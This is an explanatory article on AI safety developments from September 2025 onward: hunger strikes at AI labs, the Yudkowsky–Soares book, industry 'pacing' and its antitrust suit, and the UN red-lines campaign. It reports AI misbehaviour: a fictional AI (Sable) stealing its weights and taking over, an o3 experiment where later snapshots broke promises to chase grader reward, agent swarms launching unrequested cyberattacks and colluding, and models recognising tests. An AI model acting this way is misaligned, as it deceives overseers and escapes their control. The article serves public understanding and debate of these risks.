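# AI safety in September 2025: If Anyone Builds It, SB 53 and AI red lines

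## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, people tried to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in four separate ways. Activists fasted outside the offices of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two researchers published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. Scientists and political figures launched an appeal at the United Nations for international "red lines" on AI. California adopted an AI safety law, SB 53.

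All four concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2025 these were mostly large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were building them. Several openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some looked beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks.

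The worry about such systems centers on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers shape a model by training it, and they cannot simply write in its goals or read them off afterwards. A misaligned chatbot may be only a nuisance, but people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned system that out-planned them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. A press report quoted in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) said that two of the signatories, OpenAI's Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had since moved to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in new models.

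Safety depended mostly on the companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they would test their models for dangerous abilities and respond to what they found. Each company was to set its own threshold for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments.

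### Four fasts

Guido Reichstadter stopped eating on 31 August 2025. The next day he set up a folding chair and a sign outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He consumed only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting, and said he would continue his hunger strike until Amodei agreed.

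Reichstadter was 45. He had run a jewellery business in Florida and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI (Zhou, 2025, *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*). He had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade to declare a climate emergency. Reports differ on whether he was acting for a group. *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* (Wilkins) describes the fast as part of the work of StopAI, an activist organisation, while The SF Standard introduces him only as an activist.

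Within a week, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Remmelt (2025) reposted his announcement on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, joined Trazzi there. In Bengaluru, Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old graduate of IIT Delhi and UC Berkeley, fasted on YouTube to protest the creation of superintelligent AI. ThePrint profiled him on the thirteenth day of his fast. Shadrach said he did not intend to starve himself to death.

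Trazzi stopped first. On about 11 September, after roughly a week, he announced that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to end the fast. Sheremet continued; by one account, he had originally planned to fast for one to three weeks. According to Futurism, Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, which would mean he stopped on about 30 September. It is unclear why he stopped then, or when Sheremet and Shadrach began to eat again.

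### Two different demands

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. None of these demands depended on what other companies did.

Trazzi made a similar general appeal, calling on DeepMind's managers and staff to do everything in their power to stop the race. But his concrete request was far narrower. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Reichstadter attached no such condition to his request, although the SF Standard described both men as asking for a conditional pause.

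The difference is easiest to see with two companies, A and B, who are tied. We can score the four possible outcomes as follows, with A's score first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies keep building, they split the market and everyone lives with the danger. If both stop, each keeps its place in the market and the danger recedes. If only company A stops, B wins the market, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the world is hardly any safer because B is still building. This is the standard reply to demands like Reichstadter's, and it is correct given these numbers, although a unilateral stop might still help by setting an example or warning governments.

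Suppose instead that A promises to stop if B does. If B carries on, so does A, and A has lost nothing. If B stops, A must stop too, and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by running ahead. Without the promise, B had to fear that A would overtake it if it stopped. If B believes the promise, it can expect 1 if it carries on and 2 if it stops, so it has a new reason to stop.

The outcome depends on whether B believes A. A company could announce a halt, wait for its rival to shut down, and keep training in secret for a score of 3. Inspectors therefore need to verify the halt by checking what the data centres are doing. The promise also has to include all the serious competitors. If a company C has promised nothing, either the condition is never met and nobody stops, or A and B stop anyway and C overtakes them. The larger the group, the easier the promise is to make and the less likely it is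 that anyone will ever have to act on it. Someone also has to set a date, because two companies that have each promised to stop when the other does can both continue indefinitely without breaking their word.

A long pause would also raise a problem that verification does not solve. If chips kept improving in the meantime, many more people could build a dangerous model when the pause ended than when it began.

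### How people responded

Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September, two weeks into Reichstadter's fast. In London, by his own account, Trazzi had friendly conversations on the pavement with employees of DeepMind and other technology companies. He later wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the strikers' fears. Mikhail Samin, who also wants to stop the AI race, wrote at the time that he respected their courage but wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and when the public already sees the cause as legitimate. He thought neither condition held for a handful of outsiders asking an AI company to stop. He also doubted that fasting was a good way to inform people, because it shows that a person is frightened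 but doesn't explain why many scientists are too, which is what the public doesn't know. He thought the strike would achieve too little to justify the health risk.

Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He said he had not cast Hassabis as a villain, and that his request was reasonable given Hassabis's past remarks on safety. Samin replied that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to halt unless the US government told them to, so the promise would do little more than show where DeepMind stood. Samin suggested asking DeepMind to call on governments to stop everyone instead.

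Others in the same discussion liked the request because DeepMind could grant it without giving anything up, and the movement would gain a public victory. Samin seems right that the promise alone would not stop anything. But a company that publicly says it would join a general halt makes it harder for its rivals and for governments to claim that nobody in the industry wants one. Samin's alternative would have shown the same willingness and directed attention to the body able to enforce a halt, though Hassabis could more easily have dismissed it as a matter for politicians.

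A separate objection was that the fast was a poor way to put pressure on the companies. A company can wait out a striker who is not prepared to die, and no striker should be prepared to die, because he could do more good alive. Trazzi reportedly answered that his example might bring in other people, as it had brought in Sheremet. On that view, the fast was a painful way to get attention, and it may have worked even though the companies stayed silent.

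Trazzi had offered to look back on the argument with Samin at the end of the year. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary, which *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) presents as his best answer to Samin. He pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. That coverage counts against Samin's expectation that the press would mostly ignore the strikes. It doesn't settle the larger part of his complaint, which was about whether readers would come away better informed about the danger or merely aware that some people had stopped eating.

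### From pausing to "pacing"

Later that month, Hassabis came close to saying what Trazzi had wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near.

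Stop The AI Race, where Trazzi is an organiser, told its supporters that Hassabis was now open to a conditional pause and that this had been the DeepMind protest's main request. That reading is generous, because Trazzi had asked for a company commitment and Hassabis gave a personal opinion about a hypothetical case. Hassabis also said he had long held that opinion, so it is weak evidence that the fast changed his mind.

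The group then took the demand to the other companies. On 21 March 2026 it marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI, with Reichstadter among the marchers. The invitation now mentioned independent auditors who would check compliance. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining another march in July because he admired the demand. By then, the wording required a lab to pause only if every other major lab in the world "credibly" did the same. Both additions partly address the problem of cheating.

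In September 2026 the heads of the companies began to call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. Neither reason involved the hunger strikes. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), noted that the sudden consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

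Amodei proposed three steps that correspond fairly well to what a conditional pause lacks. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which addresses verification. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, so that the slowdown did not give the lead to a company in China.

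Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models while training continued. He did not propose a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that studying current models for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly voiced agreement with Amodei. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk posted that Amodei was right.

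These exchanges raised a legal problem that Amodei had anticipated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint decision to improve products more slowly closely resembles one. He had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs say that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

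The complaint relies on no leaked documents. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, in a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, the unilateral stop that Reichstadter demanded in September 2025 would be legal, even though it was the harder demand for a company to accept in the two-company example. The conditional promise that Trazzi wanted that month would be legally riskier, because "we will stop if you stop" has the form of an offer to a competitor.

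Officials in Washington showed little interest in removing the obstacle. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. His administration later dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

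In November, the month OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on capability, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not get there first and that people could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise is also conditional, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

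## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the argument and its critics

Samin had complained that a hunger strike shows fear without explaining it. While Reichstadter was still fasting in San Francisco, the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book-length explanation, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, and Soares is its president. Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, that Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous and changed the institute's purpose. He also contributed to the AI race he now wants to stop. According to Transformer's *Book Review* (2025), he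 introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major investor.

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Bodley Head published it in Britain two days later, according to MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), with the milder subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

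### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares are not worried about today's chatbots. They mean a machine "smarter than humanity collectively", and they decline to predict when someone will build one. Their thesis is that if anyone does so with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They get there in roughly four steps:

1. Modern AIs are "grown, not crafted", so nobody can read off from a model's insides what it will do.
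2. "You don't get what you train for." Training an AI to behave well does not give it the goals its makers had in mind.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to push humanity aside, and it would be able to.
4. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

The growing happens by gradient descent. A language model is an enormous formula containing hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Engineers feed it a piece of text and have it predict the next word. They measure its error with a score called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1. For every weight, a computer then works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would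 rise if that weight went up slightly, and adjusts the weight in the other direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The computer repeats this billions of times, and the model gradually becomes good at predicting text. Engineers write the procedure, but nobody chooses the final weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave.

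*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that any AI system trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to act as if it wants to succeed. The book uses "want" loosely, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish protects its queen and lays traps as if it wanted to win. One of its examples, retold in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers had forgotten to switch on one of the target servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

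Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain why an AI's goals would be the wrong ones. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. In prehistoric conditions, the two led to much the same behaviour. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might acquire a preference for something that accompanied approval during training. With more power over its surroundings, it could satisfy that preference in a way that had nothing to do with people's welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could foresee what the preference would be, just as nobody could have deduced sucralose from the rules of natural selection.

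The AI would not need to hate people to kill them. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests because they want the land. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody had thought possible.

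Engineers usually get dangerous technology right by failing and trying again. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. It also compares the problem to running a nuclear reactor, where a small error can escalate faster than the operators can react, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one flaw.

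### The story of Sable

In three chapters of the book, a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world. It steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody is watching and gains access to biology laboratories. It releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, which people need Sable's help to cure. It makes itself a full superintelligence, builds microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

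Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's story as an illustration for readers who can't imagine how software could hurt anyone, not as a forecast. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future, such as which moves Stockfish will make against a human player, from "easy calls", such as who will win. Sable's route is one invented example of how an AI could win.

The Sable story works as an illustration, though only against a very passive opponent. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, pointed out that Sable's makers hardly test it, that the world has no serious AI rules, and that nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague. Yet when the story opens, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. By November 2026, the real California had its AI law and Anthropic had let outside evaluators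 in. So Kraus was right that the world would not stay passive, although neither step comes close to what Yudkowsky and Soares think necessary.

### Complaints about the writing

Much of the hostility in the reviews was about the prose. Transformer's reviewer accepted the core arguments as fairly intuitive but found the writing "unbearably smug" and thought five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl were unnecessary. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), wished the book had had a better editor. She also quoted the New York Times reviewer, who had compared it to a Scientology manual. By contrast, David Shariatmadari in The Guardian called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and urged anyone who cares about the future to read it.

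None of this establishes whether the premises are true. Piper's one complaint about presentation that matters to the argument is that she had to reconstruct half of it herself. The book leaves many of its replies to objections to an online supplement that few readers will open.

Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two widely read bloggers on AI, both recommended the book to general readers, but Collier notes that they were much less certain of its main premise than its authors were.

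### Does training miss its target?

Kraus's first unsettled question is how hard alignment will be, and he doubts that the analogy with evolution can settle it. Natural selection had no engineer to pause it, check its progress and introduce test cases. AI companies can do all three, and they have commercial and legal reasons to. According to Kraus, the book's answer is that people can spot a problem without knowing how to fix it. An engineer who catches a model misbehaving can't correct its goal directly in the weights, so she can only train it further and hope that works.

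Collier objected that growing an AI might make it less alien, because the most capable models learn from text that people wrote and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, the 2023 persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. Collier answered that people can understand jealousy, and that developers had since made such outbursts extremely rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. She expected Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that a fix for a small model may fail on a far more capable one. She agreed, but thought they should at least have told readers that the fixes exist.

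She raised a more awkward objection to the first premise. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand, and he already concluded that the AIs would have alien values. He then expected the values to change abruptly as the AI improved itself. He may have been right both times, but if the danger is the same whether people grow AIs or craft them, the chapter on growing them can't add much to the book's argument.

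### An experiment with o3

The dispute is partly about facts, and in July 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that bears on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope that the model learns to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, so observers can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

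The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they measured:

gap = how often the model does X when the grader favours X − how often it does X when the grader opposes X

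The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties, negative for one that follows the leadership, and positive for one that follows the grader. The documents have to mention the leadership because a well-meaning model that read only about the grader's taste might assume everyone shared it.

The first tests covered harmless habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The models were four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than early ones did, whether the opposing party was the leadership, users or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little.

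Next they tried honesty. In one test the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then it can't complete its task without the tool. The figures are in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
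|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it predicted would score well. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. That version's average gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

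This is good evidence for a modest version of the second premise. Training for a behaviour did not determine the model's goal, and in this run more training moved the model further from what its developers wanted. But the evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the late snapshot had not received the safety training that might have corrected it. The fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

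The strong version of the premise needs more evidence than this. A grader's approval is close to the most predictable wrong goal a model could have, which fits Collier's picture of comprehensible faults better than the book's picture of alien ones. The experiment also did not test whether a model would seize power to get that approval. The researchers did detect the problem in a system too weak to kill anyone, which is some encouragement to people who hope to learn from such systems. But Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning, and they are unsure that their method will work on models clever enough to notice an implanted belief.

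### Would it want us gone, and could it manage it?

Piper thought most of the intelligent disagreement with the book concerned an assumption it barely defends, that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. Many people instead imagine a vastly better ChatGPT that answers questions about cancer and clean energy and has no further goals. Piper did not find that very reassuring, because companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently. Even a chatbot has to plan its research to answer a hard question.

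Transformer's reviewer asked why humans haven't eliminated monkeys, if a stronger species with different aims would be bound to do so. A commenter beneath the review replied that more than half of primate species are endangered as a side effect of human activity. That partly answers the question, but the surviving species survive partly because some people care about them, and an AI that cared even slightly about humans might leave them some space to live. The claim in the book's title depends on the AI not caring about humans at all, or caring in the wrong way.

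The critics disagreed about whether a misaligned AI would win. Piper thought this was the book's strongest argument. She compared humans planning to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning to steal cookies, who don't know enough to see what will give them away. She also doubted that companies would follow a good containment plan if somebody wrote one.

Kraus was less sure. He argued that intelligence is not the same as power, and that every obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could have stopped it. Companies could guard their weights better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap AI models could read everything a more capable one writes and look for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other AI agents with an interest in stopping any one from taking over.

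Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those other agents either, so the agents might side with each other. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, could point to the swarms behind the Hugging Face attacks, which had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. That makes collusion a real possibility. But those agents had escaped from a single company, OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence about whether rival systems with different training would cooperate.

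### One shot

Collier's main criticism was that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a sudden jump in AI ability but never defends that assumption. In MIRI's older writings, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, which makes it better at the research, and the cycle accelerates until one machine outmatches everybody. Collier counted two sentences about this in the book's introduction. Without the jump, she argued, engineers would meet a series of slightly more capable systems and could learn from each. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it had spent years in that range.

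Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Logically he has a point, because however slowly ability grows, some system must be the first that could kill everyone if it chose to, and nobody can test a method on such a system before it exists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares relying on tests of earlier systems to trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

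But spacecraft do reach Mars after tests on Earth, because engineers understand which conditions will differ and by how much. If each AI is only a little more capable than the last, the step into danger is also small, and methods that worked for twenty such steps have a decent chance of working for the next. If capability jumps, the earlier tests are much weaker evidence. So the claim that there is only one shot holds even without a jump, but the claim that it will almost certainly miss depends on one. Kraus similarly could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares expected such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to be fatal.

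Yudkowsky and Soares have some evidence that AI can advance quickly. In *The Problem*, an essay published a month before the book, they and their co-authors (Bensinger et al., 2025) recalled that AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. Amodei's statement in 2026 that AI systems were speeding up work on their successors also makes the feedback loop more credible than it looked to Collier. But he described an acceleration over months, which leaves at least some time to test each model.

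Kraus also raised the hope that people could use today's AIs to help align future ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That seems too strong, because an AI can be useful long before it can do the whole job, and people can often check work they could not have produced.

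### The treaty

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows which AI model will be the fatal one, it makes sense to stop before that model is built. They call for a worldwide halt, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their website, shows what one might look like. An international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would enforce the halt by tracking AI chips.

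In the book, the authors suggest that the agency should monitor any cluster of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The draft treaty doubles this to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, or their equivalent. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would touch few private individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have to keep them in declared buildings open to inspection. The draft also limits training, by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

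| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Governments must report the run in advance, and the agency may pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

For further training of an existing model, the ban starts lower, at 10^23. By comparison, SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training altogether. The chip limit also reinforces the training limit. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24.

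Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI techniques, because these would let the same chips do more. They would back the whole arrangement with force, including by bombing data centres in countries that refuse to comply.

Transformer's reviewer found these measures understandable given the authors' beliefs, but thought the book had not shown why milder ones would fail. According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies are impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy if implemented. She adds that the case for the proposals depends on the particular scenario in which a single AI suddenly becomes superhuman.

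Piper reports Yudkowsky's view that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it first and let the engineers investigate afterwards. One can accept that reasoning at much lower odds, without sharing the certainty in the book's title. Piper did not think the book had proved its case, but she still wanted governments to forbid companies from building superintelligence. Lower odds do weaken the case for these particular limits, which would cost a great deal and would forbid research on the very models that could help show how large the danger is.

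In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. In May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a revised agreement kept the same limits on chips and training. The company heads who began calling for a slowdown that September wanted something much weaker. Under Amodei's "pacing", his company would keep training models far above every limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

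## The Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. A red line here is an AI use or behaviour that states agree to prohibit under all circumstances. The signatories wanted governments to reach an international agreement on such lines by the end of 2026. This was a narrower request than the worldwide halt Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for in their book, published six days earlier.

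Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety in Paris; The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. They included nine former heads of state or ministers and 10 Nobel laureates, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. By the summer of 2026, the campaign's website listed over 300 people and 90 organisations, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

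Some signatories worked for companies that the red lines would bind. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed at the launch, as did Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Their employers are not on the list of organisations, although the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

### What the signatories want to prohibit

The short text they signed calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms", building on existing rules and company promises such as those made in Seoul. It describes dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but endorses no particular line. The organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. Leaving the lines undefined postponed the hardest part of the work, but it probably made signatures easier to collect, since people who disagree about autonomous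 weapons can still agree that some limits should exist.

The campaign's website gives examples of red lines. Some would limit how people use AI, by prohibiting social scoring, mass surveillance and handing over nuclear launch decisions to AI. Others would limit what the system itself may do, whoever is giving the instructions. For instance, developers would have to build a model so that it never helped anyone make a biological weapon, even when a user tried to trick it.

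For example, a red line on the use of AI in nuclear launch would commit states not to delegate launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI. The ban on delegating launch authority is clear enough, because a human must give the order. It is harder to define "critical" decisions. If an AI system warned a president that missiles would land in six minutes and recommended a response, the president would still decide, but with little to go on except the system's output. The agreement would have to settle whether that is allowed.

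Detecting a breach would be very difficult. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software running in a command bunker, and no nuclear power is likely to show that software to inspectors. Other governments might hear of a breach from a spy or a defector. They could then protest or impose sanctions, but the UN Security Council could do little against its five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons and a veto. The main reason leaders would respect the red line is that few would want a machine to be able to start a war without them. The presidents of the United States and China agreed on the principle in 2024 without any inspectors.

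Self-replication is one behaviour that a red line could cover. The campaign suggests prohibiting AI systems that are capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. Read strictly, "capable" covers many systems, because any agent that can run commands on a computer can in principle copy files. Prohibiting only the act of copying would be narrower, but the rule would then apply only once a copy existed. By 2026 AI systems were also helping to build their successors under human direction, so a regulator would have to decide whether one authorisation could cover a whole year of such research or only a single experiment.

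Testers can at least look for this behaviour by placing a model in a sealed network, leaving its own weights and the passwords to some rented servers within reach, and watching what it does. Once the model is in service, its developer can monitor the network for a very large outgoing file. But a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed the call, has warned that frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them.

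If a model failed the test, the developer could withhold it, and a national regulator could refuse it a licence. An escaped model would be much worse, because somebody would have to persuade cloud companies in several countries to shut down the copies within hours, and no international body has the power to order that.

### From treaty to inspectors

The organisers imagine enforcement at three levels. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so companies could not move to a laxer country. National governments would turn it into law, license advanced AI systems, require audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check systems from any company or country. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with a similar agency, but its inspectors would mostly count chips. Red-line inspectors would have the harder job of judging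 what a model might do.

The campaign cites earlier treaties as evidence that states can agree on red lines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention date from the Cold War, when the main parties deeply distrusted each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

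These are real successes, but they don't all support the same conclusion. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, another of the campaign's precedents, is not binding. The chemical weapons treaty is the best model for what the signatories want, and its inspectors look for substances and factories that they can see and sample.

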